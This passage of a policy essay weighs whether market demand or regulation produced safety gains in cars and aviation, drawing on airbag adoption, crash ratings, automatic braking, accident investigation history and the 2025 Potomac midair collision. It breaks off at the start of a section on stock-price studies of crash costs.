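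The timing of airbag adoption closely fits the passive-restraint rule. The Christian Science Monitor's counts, divided by total car sales, imply that about 4 percent of 1988 cars and 7 percent of 1989 cars had airbags. The forecast was a third for 1990, when the required share of cars with passive restraints jumped from 40 percent to 100 percent.

Chrysler led the change in 1988, when it made driver airbags standard on six car lines, from the Dodge Daytona to the LeBaron convertible, according to Automotive Fleet's *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags* (1988). This surprised safety campaigners, because Lee Iacocca, by then Chrysler's chairman, had denounced airbags for years. By 1990 he was calling them "the most important safety advancement since four-wheel brakes". Chrysler advertised airbags heavily, so it plainly expected them to attract customers, but Rohlfs and colleagues note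 that it gave regulation as the main reason for its decision. Everyone in the industry whom Abeles and colleagues interviewed also ranked regulation first and demand second.

In 1988 the insurer USAA offered a $300 bonus, more than half of Stempel's price, to policyholders who bought or leased a car with an airbag. It also began arranging prizes such as cruises for salespeople who sold these cars. Dealers had talked customers out of airbags in the 1970s, so rewarding salespeople addressed a known obstacle.

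Japanese manufacturers are better evidence for Mannering and Winston, because most of them had met the 1990 deadline with cheaper automatic belts and had no legal reason to do more. In the 1990 model year, only 6 percent of Japanese cars sold in America had airbags, compared with a third of American makers' cars. By the 1992 model year the Japanese share was 54 percent, slightly higher than the American share. The 1991 law requiring airbags cannot explain much of this, because the president signed it in December, when 1992 models were already on sale, and its deadline was years away. The Japanese firms seem to have switched because they were losing customers who wanted airbags.

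But those customers were choosing between an airbag and an automatic belt that many people found awkward. Abeles and colleagues suggest that some bought airbags mainly to avoid the belts, so part of the $331 may reflect dislike of a device that the rule had put in the other cars. Without the rule, the alternative would have been an ordinary belt, and the premium for an airbag would probably have been lower.

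Mercatus Center's *Advanced Air Bags* (1998) quotes NHTSA as writing that a "strong market preference for air bags" led manufacturers towards fitting them in all cars and light trucks, which supports the market view. Its author, Susan Dudley, concluded that federal action had followed the industry instead of driving it. She is right about the 1991 law but not about the 1984 rule. Without that rule, there might have been no Chrysler fleet with air bags for Japanese firms to compete with, and perhaps no experience of air bags for buyers to hear about.

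Patent counts support the same conclusion. American patents relevant to airbags fell from 871 before 1980 to 270 in the 1980s, when the government repealed its requirement and then restored it. They rose to 1,393 in the first half of the 1990s and 3,516 in the second. A growing market would also attract inventors, so the counts cannot separate the effect of the law from that of demand. They suggest, however, that little of the work would have happened while both were uncertain.

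### What happened to sales and to unregulated equipment

Car makers had long feared that the cost of airbags would drive customers away. To test this, Abeles and colleagues tracked individual car models from 1989 to 2002. When a model gained an airbag as standard, its annual sales rose by about 1,000 cars on average, although its price rose by about $750. Across all models and years, sales fell by about 2,250 and prices rose by about $500. The gain is small compared with the ordinary swings in a model's sales, which were around 18,000 cars. Manufacturers may also have added airbags when they redesigned a car, which attracts buyers anyway. The figures are therefore fairly good evidence that airbags did not hurt sales, but only weak evidence that they increased them.

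Anti-lock brakes give some idea of how far equipment spreads when no law requires it. In the early 1990s experts predicted that they would be standard on almost all cars by the end of the decade. European makers fitted them to nearly all the cars they sold in America, but American makers levelled off below 70 percent and Japanese makers were at about half. General Motors then removed anti-lock brakes and side airbags from the standard equipment of most of its 2003 models, saving about $160 a car on the brakes and $60 on the airbags. One industry official told researchers that 85 percent of buyers value safety features highly and 15 percent will pay for them.

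The comparison is not quite fair to buyers, since there was little proof that anti-lock brakes saved lives. But General Motors' decision shows that a company can remove voluntary equipment when money is short, which it could not do with front airbags because they were required by law.

### Airbags in used cars

Rohlfs and colleagues studied demand for airbags through the prices of used cars in the 1990s and 2000s. Each model got airbags all at once, so a 1993 sedan might have none while the 1994 version had one and was otherwise nearly the same car. Comparing the prices of model years just before and just after the switch should isolate what buyers paid for the airbag, provided nothing else important changed. The researchers combined two price guides with registrations and death records for hundreds of car models.

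They then used the slow spread of airbags through the used-car market to estimate how much different buyers would pay. When few used cars had airbags, only the keenest buyers got one, and their eagerness set the price. As airbags became common, the price had to fall until less eager buyers would take them. Following the price down year by year traces the demand curve. To turn the price into the value that buyers placed on their own safety, the researchers used

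implied value of a life = extra price paid ÷ reduction in the risk of death over the car's remaining years.

A buyer who pays $2,000 for an airbag that cuts the risk of dying by 200 in a million, for example, is acting as if a life were worth $10 million. The main results for driver airbags, in 2010 dollars, were:

| Buyer | Extra price for a driver airbag | Implied value of a life |
|---|---|---|
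| Keener than three-quarters of buyers | $1,881 to $8,117 | $7.9 million to $17.3 million |
| Middle buyer | $1,126 to $3,952 | $6.6 million to $13.0 million |
| Keener than only a quarter of buyers | −$1,146 to $386 | −$9.6 million to $2.9 million |

The middle buyer's valuation is higher than most earlier estimates, which suggests that ordinary people pay for safety when they can see it. The middle buyer would have paid Stempel's $500, about $880 in 2010 dollars, but the buyer in the bottom row would not. If these estimates are right, and costs had stayed near that level, between half and three-quarters of buyers would have bought airbags without a law.

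Rohlfs and colleagues attribute the negative values to distrust of airbags. From 1996 the press reported that airbags were killing children and short drivers. In a 1997 survey, 26 percent of people said their view of airbags had worsened over the past three years, and about 19 percent said it had improved. A small woman who sat close to the wheel had good reason to pay less for an early airbag, so a law requiring airbags would override some well-informed buyers.

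The estimates are shaky. Raw prices show no jump when a model gained airbags, and the premium appears only once the analysis allows it to change from year to year. The 1991 estimate, about $2,000 to $7,800, lies outside the data, since the two price guides began in 1993 and 1997. The method also assumes that tastes stayed constant while supply grew. Mannering and Winston found tastes changing quickly in the early 1990s, and the bad news of 1996 probably changed them again, so part of the fall in price may reflect falling demand.

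Passenger airbags prevented about 4 deaths a year per million cars, compared with about 20 for driver airbags, because the passenger seat is often empty. Yet Rohlfs and colleagues estimate that in the early years buyers paid at least as much for passenger airbags as for driver airbags, which implies that the median buyer valued a life at as much as $115 million. They suggest that people relied on gut feeling or wanted equal protection for their families. Either way, buyers were paying for a feature they could see on the specification sheet, and the price had little to do with how many lives it saved.

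### Crash ratings and what they test

Buyers can see whether a car has airbags, but they have to rely on other people's tests to judge the rest of its crashworthiness. NHTSA began crashing new cars into a barrier and publishing the results with the 1979 model year, at 35 miles per hour, 5 above the legal standard. It introduced star ratings with the 1994 models. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety followed in 1995 with a test that concentrates the force on one side of the car's front. Euro NCAP, which European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups support, published its first ratings in 1997. Taxpayers funded NHTSA's programme and insurers funded the institute's. No car maker set up any of these programmes, although makers of safe cars had the most to gain from a trusted rating.

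The Rover 100, a small British car whose design dated from 1980, earned one star in Euro NCAP's first results. Its sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making it within a year. The car was already due for replacement, so the rating probably hastened its end without being the only cause.

The effect on design is easier to see. Manufacturers complained in 1997 that the Euro NCAP crash test was so severe that no car could earn four stars. Volvo's S40 earned four a few months later, and in 2001 Renault's Laguna became the first car to earn five. In 2002 the Swedish researchers Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall found that cars with three or four stars were about 30 percent safer in collisions between cars than those with two stars or no rating. Car makers already had the engineering ability to build these cars, and they did so once poor results became public.

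Ratings encourage manufacturers to improve what the test measures, however. In 2012 the insurers' institute introduced a harder crash test that struck only the outer edge of the car's front on the driver's side, and manufacturers strengthened their cars to pass it. In 2016 the institute repeated the test on the passenger's side of seven small sport-utility vehicles that had its top rating for the driver's side. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, did as well. Some makers had reinforced only the side that the institute was testing. The institute began rating the passenger's side the next year, and manufacturers improved that too.

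This supports the case for customer demand more than the airbag figures do, since no law required good ratings. But buyers were responding to a measurement that someone else had designed, paid for, and kept improving as manufacturers caught up with it.

### The same makers in other countries

If manufacturers built safe cars because customers everywhere valued safety, each company's cars should protect people about equally well wherever they were sold. Global NCAP, a British charity that promotes crash testing in poorer countries, tested this in India. In January 2014 it published results for the basic versions, without airbags, of five popular small cars from Suzuki, Tata, Ford, Hyundai and Volkswagen. All five earned zero stars for adult protection in crash tests at 64 kilometres per hour.

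Volkswagen's car was the Polo, whose European version had earned five stars in 2009. The Indian version's body held up well, and its main fault was the lack of airbags. Volkswagen withdrew the version without them and made two airbags standard in India. Global NCAP gave the new version four stars. Volkswagen already had the parts and the knowledge, so a lack of technology cannot explain the difference between the European and Indian cars. Indian buyers were poorer and may have preferred a cheaper car, but they had never seen a crash rating for the Indian Polo, and Volkswagen changed the car soon after one was published.

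In 2016 Nissan still sold the Tsuru in Mexico without airbags. The car was a version of a Sentra that Nissan had stopped selling in the United States in the 1990s. That year the insurers' institute, Global NCAP and its Latin American partner crashed a new Tsuru into a new Nissan Versa from the American market. The test indicated minor injuries for the Versa's driver, while the Tsuru's driver would probably have died. Just before the groups released the result, Nissan announced that it would stop making the Tsuru in May 2017.

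Regulation added to the pressure from publicity. Earlier in 2016, Mexico had adopted a rule that would require airbags in new cars within a few years, so the Tsuru would soon have been discontinued anyway. Mexicans who wanted a safer Nissan could have bought one for more money, but many chose the Tsuru because it was cheap. Taxi owners who bought it saved money at some risk to their passengers, who had no say in the purchase.

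The evidence from richer countries without an American-style airbag mandate is more favorable to the market. Airbag production for Europe grew from 7.8 million units in 1995 to 24.8 million in 2000, and for Japan from 3.7 million to 13.1 million. Customers there may well have wanted airbags, but Abeles and colleagues attribute the start of this growth to the American requirement, which had built the industry and brought costs down. European governments also introduced a frontal crash test for new car designs in 1998, which airbags made easier to pass.

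### Volvo's three-point belt

People who believe that markets reward safety often cite Volvo. In 1959 it began fitting its cars with three-point belts, which hold both the lap and the chest, and let rivals use the design. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) describes this as a bet that succeeded, since Volvo became one of the world's best-known car brands. Arbel wants governments to offer AI developers tax credits and prizes to encourage similar bets.

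Only a fairly small part of the story is documented. Volvo's engineer Nils Bohlin designed the belt, and the American patent dates from 1962. Volvo fitted the belt nine years before federal law required belts in American cars. Arbel cites no licence or record from the time showing the terms on which rivals could use it, and the figure of more than a million lives saved comes from Volvo. The essay also gives no sales figures to show that the belt, rather than sturdy cars and decades of advertising, brought Volvo customers.

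Even if every detail is right, the story of Volvo letting rivals use its seat belt patent for free is awkward for the view that demand is enough. A company that expected customers to pay extra for a better belt would have reason to keep rivals from copying it. Volvo gave up that advantage, which was admirable but not a way to make money from the belt. Rivals did not rush to use the free design either. American manufacturers already fitted lap belts as standard, but they left out the shoulder belt until federal rules were arriving, so the price of the patent was not the obstacle.

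### The automatic braking pledge

Automatic emergency braking, in which sensors apply the brakes when a driver fails to, is a recent case of manufacturers adopting a safety feature several years before any law required it. In 2016 IIHS and NHTSA persuaded 20 manufacturers to promise it on at least 95 percent of their vehicles. The deadline was 2023 for vehicles up to 8,500 pounds and 2026 for those up to 10,000 pounds, a class that includes large pickups. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all 20 have now kept the promise. Stellantis, the last to finish, fitted the system to all its heavier vehicles built in the year to August 2026.

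Customer demand only partly explains the automatic braking pledge, because a regulator and the insurers organised it. The pledge also set a low standard. A car met it by slowing 10 miles per hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles per hour, or by slowing 5 in both. Slowing from 25 to 15 miles per hour removes 64 percent of a car's energy before impact, but slowing from 62 to 52 removes only about 30 percent, and the most severe crashes happen at these higher speeds.

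Many current systems do much better than that. IIHS partly credits its own tests, including a pedestrian test introduced in 2019 and a higher-speed vehicle-to-vehicle test introduced in 2024, whose targets include motorcycles and lorry trailers. IIHS is judging its own work, but the pattern matches the earlier crash ratings, in which manufacturers met a minimum and then improved when somebody published a harder test.

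The federal rule NHTSA issued in 2024 requires far more. Systems must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour and must detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. Large manufacturers were to comply by September 2029. On November 24, 2026, the agency proposed moving that date to September 2031, with another year for small manufacturers. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the proposal to tests of 2025 models, in which systems struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for evidence on false alarms, since unnecessary hard braking can cause a crash.

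Ten years after the pledge, nearly every new car had automatic braking, but the systems were least dependable in the conditions where failure does the most damage. Demand had produced the feature and some reliability, but less reliability in those conditions. The rule may also have required more than engineers could deliver by 2029, in which case the shortfall reflects the limits of the technology more than those of the market. Nobody has shown which explanation is right. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) argues that the delay is unnecessary and puts road users in further danger.

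The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final decision. Manufacturers deciding how much to spend on braking systems that work in the dark must guess whether the deadline will change, as General Motors had to guess about airbags in the 1970s.

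## Institutional history: how aviation accident investigation arose

Congress mandated federal safety standards for cars in 1966, after losing patience with car makers. Much of the aviation industry had asked for federal regulation forty years earlier, and airlines have since helped officials work out why their own aircraft crashed. Aviation is therefore the best case for the view that market pressure delivers reliability, because an airline that fears losing passengers has reason to want crashes explained. To judge how much that fear achieved, we need to know who asked for each step, who paid for it, and what happened when nobody had to act.

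### Why a young industry asked for rules

In the early 1920s, no federal law in the United States regulated who could fly an aircraft or what condition it had to be in. Barnstormers, travelling pilots who sold rides and stunts, often flew worn-out military surplus, and newspapers covered their crashes heavily. Companies that hoped to build a serious aviation business thought the crashes frightened off passengers and investors and made insurance expensive. Their trade association, the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, campaigned for federal licences for pilots and aircraft, with the support of Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary.

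An industry with a shared reputation can gain from rules that no member would follow alone. Suppose each of ten equal airlines will have one fatal crash in the next decade unless it spends $30 million on prevention, and each crash costs every airline $10 million in lost bookings. If we ignore the cost of the wrecked aircraft, an airline that acts alone spends $30 million to save $10 million. If a rule makes all ten act, each spends $30 million and saves $100 million. Such an airline will welcome regulation that also binds its rivals.

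Passengers were not yet the carriers' main source of money, however. According to Borenstein and Rose (2007), *How Airline Markets Work...Or Do They?*, Congress opened airmail to private bidders in 1925, and later amendments let the Post Office pay carriers more than the mail was expected to earn. The firms that asked for regulation wanted the government's confidence as well as the public's.

The Air Commerce Act of May 1926 made the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft, and setting traffic rules. It also required the department to investigate accidents and publish their causes. At first, the department released statistics but mostly kept its findings on particular crashes private, partly because it feared they would be used in lawsuits. In March 1931 a Fokker airliner crashed in Kansas and killed Knute Rockne, the most famous football coach in the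 country. Under pressure from newspapers, officials offered several conflicting explanations before blaming the aircraft's wooden wing and grounding similar Fokkers.

In 1934 Congress let the Commerce Department summon witnesses and hold public hearings, and barred the use of its accident reports in lawsuits. Since then, companies have opened their records to investigators in exchange for legal limits on how others can use them.

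### Who should investigate the regulator?

The Commerce Department investigated crashes but also ran the radio beacons that pilots followed, so it could be investigating its own mistakes. In 1935 an airliner crash in Missouri killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The department's investigators mainly faulted the airline, while a Senate committee blamed the department. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 created an Air Safety Board to investigate crashes separately from the officials who ran the airways.

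Airline executives had wanted the 1938 law for a different reason. Borenstein and Rose describe them as eager to escape price competition, and the law controlled fares and protected them from new rivals for forty years. President Roosevelt abolished the Air Safety Board in 1940 and gave its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote safety rules. American airlines had flown without a fatal crash since March 1939, but one occurred two months after the change. Pilots blamed the reorganisation, though seventeen months without a fatal crash is too short a record to show that the old board had prevented crashes.

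The decades of fixed fares offer a rough test of passenger demand for safety. Airlines could not undercut one another, so they competed on schedules and other aspects of service. They could also have offered extra safety, but they spent their money on more frequent flights, which fits Savage's view that passengers could not recognise a safer airline. After Congress ended price control in 1978, federal safety rules stayed in place, and Borenstein and Rose report little evidence that economic regulation and safety regulation had much effect on each other.

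### The Comet and the Grand Canyon

Britain's de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up near the island of Elba and killed all 35 people aboard. Its operator, the state-owned airline BOAC, withdrew its Comets, made dozens of changes to fix possible causes, and resumed flights in March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples.

The Royal Navy raised much of the Elba wreck from the seabed, and a government laboratory at Farnborough put a complete Comet cabin in a tank of water. Engineers pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights. They used water because a cabin full of compressed air would have exploded when it failed. The cabin burst after 3,057 cycles, including its earlier flights, when a crack spread from the corner of an opening. Metal under repeated stress can crack at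 loads it would easily bear once, and sharp corners concentrate the stress.

In De Havilland's own test, a section of cabin had survived about 18,000 cycles, but the company had first subjected it to a much higher pressure, which slightly stretched the metal at the weak points and made it last longer. The public inquiry under Lord Cohen, which sat in late 1954, did not find the company negligent. De Havilland had a strong commercial reason to find the fault, since its future depended on the aircraft, but still missed it. The navy and a state laboratory found it only after two disasters. Publication also made the findings available to Boeing and Douglas, which were designing the jets that would outsell the Comet. A company that had paid for the research itself would have had reason to keep it secret.

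On June 30, 1956, a TWA Constellation and a United DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board the two planes. Controllers did not separate aircraft in that airspace, so the pilots had to see and avoid each other. Officials already knew that air traffic control was out of date, but Congress had not paid to modernise it. No airline could have solved the problem by spending more on its own aircraft, because a radar network serves all aircraft.

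Congress then funded radar. In the spring of 1958 two more airliners collided with military jets, and that August Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency to manage civil and military traffic together. When the agency moved into the new Department of Transportation in 1967 and became the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Congress gave accident investigation to a new body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The board depended on the department for administration until 1975, when a new law made it fully independent.

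### How an investigation works

The board does not write aviation rules, certify aircraft or fine anyone, so it can blame the FAA, which does. It has only a few hundred staff and relies on the companies involved for knowledge of their equipment. By law, the FAA takes part in every aviation investigation. The board usually invites the airline, the makers of the aircraft and engines, and the unions as "parties" that supply experts and help to collect facts. It excludes lawyers and insurers. Its staff write the analysis, and its members vote on the probable cause.

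Parties gain a lot when a finding blames someone else, and RAND researchers who reviewed the board around 2000 warned about this conflict of interest. The defence is that no one else knows the aircraft as well, and that the parties watch one another, since a manufacturer and a pilots' union seldom want the same conclusion.

Flight recorders make investigators less dependent on what the parties say. David Warren, an Australian scientist who had worked on the Comet problem, proposed recording cockpit conversations in 1954. Australian officials showed little interest, and pilots feared being spied on. Australia made recorders compulsory after a 1960 crash that investigators could not explain. The United States required data recorders on large airliners from 1958 and voice recorders from the mid-1960s. Recorders are an unusually clear example of equipment that passengers do not demand, because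 a recorder helps only people on later flights, including those of rival airlines.

Federal law still keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, although courts accept the factual records. Families can and often do sue, but they must prove their case without the board's opinion. Under international guidance, investigators should issue a final report within twelve months where possible, according to *NTSB Final Report* (Wood, 2026).

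The board then makes recommendations, which are not binding, as Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation* notes. The FAA must respond to them but may decline to adopt them. By the board's count, recipients eventually adopt more than 80 percent of its recommendations. Some of the others are important, and even an accepted warning can fail to prevent an accident if the remedy is weak, as happened with the DC-10's cargo door in the 1970s.

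### Learning from crashes that did not happen

On December 1, 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had begun to collect anonymous reports from its pilots, so it learned of the near miss and warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

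United had a good internal safety system but no duty to warn its competitor. If passengers blamed all airlines equally for a crash, United had a reason to pass on the warning, but a weak one compared with the inconvenience of creating a channel to share it.

The FAA set up a system for reporting safety problems in 1975 and found that pilots would not readily confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the collection of reports. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before they share a report. The FAA agreed to waive penalties for most unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The reports can show that a procedure is confusing but not how often it goes wrong, because nobody knows how many pilots stay silent.

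### The joint programme and the long-run record

A series of crashes in the mid-1990s, including the loss of a ValuJet DC-9 and a TWA 747 within ten weeks in 1996, led a commission under Vice President Al Gore to call for an 80 percent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. In 1997 regulators, manufacturers, airlines and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which looks for patterns that precede crashes and agrees on ways to interrupt them. Higgins writes in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* that the team's members decided early that airlines would not compete on safety and would share data openly. He would like AI companies to form a similar group.

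The team later reported that the risk of death on American airlines had fallen 83 percent in the ten years to 2007. The programme cannot account for all of that fall. Savage's figure of a 90 percent fall over thirty-five years implies a decline of a little over 6 percent a year, which would have cut the risk by almost half in a decade without any new effort. The starting years were also unusually bad. Even so, the risk in 2007 was about a third of what it would have been if the old trend had continued.

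The rest of the world gives another rough comparison. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and his colleagues have estimated the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight:

| Period | Passengers carried for each passenger killed |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

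Worldwide risk halved between the 1990s and the following decade, while the American programme reported a larger fall. The comparison is some evidence that the programme helped, but it does not show by how much, because the two measures differ and airlines everywhere were buying better aircraft and warning systems at the time.

Econlib (2021) quotes the journalist Andy Pasztor, who wrote that American airlines then carried more than eight billion passengers over twelve years without a fatal crash. This is slightly too generous, since one passenger died after an engine failure in 2018 and another when an airliner ran off a runway in Alaska in 2019. It also leaves out the two crashes of the 737 MAX, an American design, because foreign airlines were flying the planes. Still, two deaths among eight billion passengers is a far better record than that of any other form of transport.

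### Do airlines share because of passengers or because of the law?

One explanation for this cooperation is that passengers may avoid every airline after a crash, so each airline has a commercial interest in its rivals' safety. This fits the campaign for the 1926 Act, the airlines' silence about safety in their advertising, and the timing of the joint programme, which followed crashes that frightened the public.

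Airlines also have reasons to hide their data, since a plaintiff's lawyer, a newspaper or an enforcement officer could use a list of their near misses against them. They shared flight data freely only after they had legal protection. In 1996 Congress let the FAA withhold voluntarily submitted safety information from the public, and in 2001 the FAA adopted a rule against punishing airlines or pilots on the basis of flight-data programmes, except for crimes or deliberate acts. Pilots also wanted protection. In 2008 the reporting programme for pilots at American Airlines lapsed for a time because the company and the union could not agree on protection from discipline, although passengers were no less afraid of crashes than the year before.

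Fear of a shared loss gives airlines a reason to want the system, and legal protection makes it safe for each of them to join. Neither guarantees that anyone will act on the data. Whether airlines act depends partly on the equipment involved. After a 1995 crash into a Colombian mountain, American and United committed to fitting an improved terrain warning system before the FAA required it in 2000. The warning system protects the aircraft that carries it, whereas with equipment that prevents collisions between aircraft, an airline's safety depends partly on what other operators have installed.

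In *Oral Testimony before the Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) recounts that American investigators first urged a collision warning system for all civil aircraft after a midair collision in Indiana killed 83 people in 1969. TCAS, the system airliners now carry, became compulsory only after a 1986 collision over Los Angeles led Congress to require it. Airlines also feared collisions throughout that period.

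### The warnings before the Washington collision

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet flying as American Airlines flight 5342 collided over the Potomac River near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. It was the deadliest American air accident since 2001. The jet was about to land on a runway whose approach crossed a helicopter route. At the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet, a helicopter over the river's eastern shore would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on a normal approach.

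The NTSB found that the probable cause of the midair collision over the Potomac River was the FAA's management of the airspace. According to AeroXplorer's *100% Preventable*, the finding cites the placement of the route, the failure to regularly review it and the available data, and the "failure to act on recommendations to mitigate the risk". The board also found that controllers relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid other traffic, and that the Army's safety management had missed the danger. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) lists 74 findings and 50 recommendations.

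The reporting systems had worked to the extent that they collected warnings. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that the board had counted 85 voluntary reports by airline pilots of close calls with helicopters near the airport between February 2020 and October 2024. Radar data from 2018 to early 2025 contained 348 encounters within 500 feet. An automated FAA system flagged 874 events around the airport in the three years to May 2025, but reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, partly because they were checking whether anyone had broken a rule.

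After a near miss in 2013, controllers at the airport formed a group that proposed moving or removing the stretch of the helicopter route beside it. When nothing came of that, the group asked the FAA to mark dangerous spots on the helicopter chart. The agency refused because, it said, "hotspots" referred to places on the airfield surface.

The FAA's promise not to punish people for reporting was less secure than it looked. Controllers had filed 520 safety reports about the airport between 2011 and 2023 and told investigators they felt comfortable doing so. But some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising concerns, and one specialist would speak to the board only after she retired. At the public hearing, the board seated FAA managers apart from their subordinates because it suspected the managers' presence was influencing the answers.

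Much of the data also failed to reach people who could have used it. The Army did not take part in the national data-sharing system and had no programme to monitor its helicopters' flight data, so it did not know that its pilots often flew above the route's altitude limit. PSA Airlines, which operated flight 5342, did take part, but it could not see the FAA's radar measurements. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off collision alarms in airliners, and one that found out changed its procedures.

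This case counts against both explanations of data sharing. The airlines' fear of a crash got the close calls reported, but no airline could redraw the route, and the Army has no passengers to lose. The FAA had the authority and most of the evidence, but it did nothing effective for more than eleven years. In 2023 local air traffic managers asked for fewer arrivals per hour, one of the few remedies that did not depend on redrawing the route, but the FAA took the request no further because it was "too political".

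The clean fatality record may have made the danger easier to overlook. The 60 passengers who died on flight 5342 add about one death per 130 million passengers to a record covering eight billion. A hazard can therefore be serious at one airport while the national average looks almost perfect, so near-miss counts are more useful than death counts when deaths are this rare.

### The displays that nobody had to fit

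Since 2020 most aircraft in busy American airspace have had to broadcast their position, using equipment called ADS-B Out. A receiver called ADS-B In shows pilots the aircraft around them and can warn them aloud. In 2008 the board urged the FAA to require the receiver too. It repeated the advice for some commercial flights after a 2019 collision in Alaska. In November 2024, ten weeks before the Washington collision, the FAA replied that it would not pursue additional requirements.

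The jet's TCAS announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before impact, but it could not tell the pilots to climb or descend because its designers had disabled those instructions near the ground to avoid false alarms. In the board's simulation, an ADS-B In system would have given an audible alert 59 seconds before the collision, with the helicopter's direction and distance. ADS-B In is most useful when other aircraft broadcast, but the Black Hawk was not broadcasting. An exemption for sensitive military flights allowed this, and the helicopter's equipment had the wrong settings anyway.

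The FAA had reasons for refusing to require receivers. The Air Current reports that when the agency wrote the broadcasting rule, it considered the standards for receivers too undeveloped to estimate the cost, and the law required it to weigh costs against benefits. Homendy counts 281 deaths since 2008 in accidents and incidents where aircraft collided or came too close, or 214 in about seventeen years without the Washington crash. At $10 million a life, preventing those 214 deaths would have been worth roughly $125 million a year, and receivers would have prevented only some of them. That might or might not have justified fitting every aircraft, but an average of past accidents would give little weight to the risk of a collision involving a full airliner, because there had been none for decades.

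Operators' voluntary choices are more telling. Many private pilots, who would themselves die in a collision, bought portable receivers for a few hundred dollars and used them with a tablet. Airlines fitted receivers unevenly. American Airlines (2025) put them in its entire fleet of more than 300 Airbus A321s and stressed that they let aircraft land closer together as well as improving safety. In a trial at Dallas, they allowed four or five more landings an hour on each runway and saved 490,000 pounds of fuel in the first year, according to AVweb's *Survey Points to ADS-B In Readiness Gap*. The fuel would be worth only about $180,000 at $2.50 a gallon, so most of the commercial value must come from the extra landings.

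Passengers on flight 5342 had bought tickets from the same airline, but they flew on a CRJ, and nobody had developed the receiver for that type. The company that supports the CRJ confirmed to The Air Current that it had no receiver option, although about 600 of the jets, including a business version, were flying in the United States. A ticket buyer had no practical way to learn this. Among operators surveyed by Acron, a firm that sells aircraft electronics, 38 percent named cost as a barrier to fitting receivers and 26 percent named the lack of a mandate.

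### Congress and the receivers in 2026

The ROTOR Act, which would require receivers wherever aircraft must already broadcast, passed the Senate unanimously in December 2025. American Airlines publicly backed it, even though the company was already free to fit the equipment to any aircraft that could take it. The reasoning is the same as in 1926, since a receiver is worth more when a law makes all other aircraft visible.

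In February 2026 the Pentagon withdrew its support for the bill, and the House then voted 264 to 133 in favour, one vote short of the two-thirds needed under fast-track rules (Reuters, *US House fails to pass aviation safety bill after Pentagon drops support*, 2026). Sam Graves, chair of the House transportation committee, called the bill an "unworkable government mandate" and thought it would burden some pilots (OPB, *U.S. House rejects aviation safety bill after Pentagon abruptly withdraws support*, 2026). He favoured a rival bill, the ALERT Act. The board objected that the first version of the ALERT Act did not require receivers as widely as the board had recommended. *NTSB supports revised House aviation safety bill* (Funk, 2026) reports that the board endorsed a stronger version in March. The House passed that version in April by 396 votes to 10.

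Negotiators settled the civilian terms in November and the military ones on December 7, 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) says the agreed bill requires receivers and narrows the military exemption, so routine and training flights must broadcast. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reports that leaders expected to attach it to a year-end package and that a vote was likely that week. The earlier Senate and House versions both gave operators until the end of 2031 to comply, twenty-three years after the board first asked for the receivers.

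## Stock-price and booking studies: whether crashes cost airlines and aircraft makers

Fear of losing passengers can make an airline safer only if a crash costs it something. Economists have measured that cost in share prices and bookings. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, reviewed the early studies, which covered crashes from the 1960s to 1989. Later researchers applied the same methods to fines and the Boeing 737 MAX.

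### How an event study works

To measure how far a share price departs from its expected path, an event study takes four steps:

1. Find the first trading day on which investors could react. A DC-10 crashed in Chicago on Friday, May 25, 1979, after the market had closed for a holiday weekend, so the first useful price is Tuesday's.
2. Use an earlier period to work out how the share normally moves with the market. Funari (2011), in *Public and Private Safety Enforcement in the Air Transportation Industry*, found that when the market moved by 1 percent, airline shares moved by about 1.16 percent.
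3. Predict the share's return for the day of the news and subtract it from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return.
4. Add up the abnormal returns over a few days and average them over many events.

As a formula,

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return),

where *a* is the share's usual drift and *b* its usual sensitivity to the market. Suppose the market falls 1 percent and an airline's share falls 3 percent. If *a* is close to zero and *b* is 1.16, the abnormal return is −1.84 percent. Multiplying that by the company's market value gives investors' estimate, in dollars, of the future profit it has lost.

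Averaging across crashes matters because an airline's share price can easily move by 2 percent on a day without news, so the movement after a single crash proves little. The method also does not show why a share price fell. Investors may expect passengers to leave, but they may also expect lawsuits, higher insurance premiums or new rules.

### What a fatal crash costs an airline

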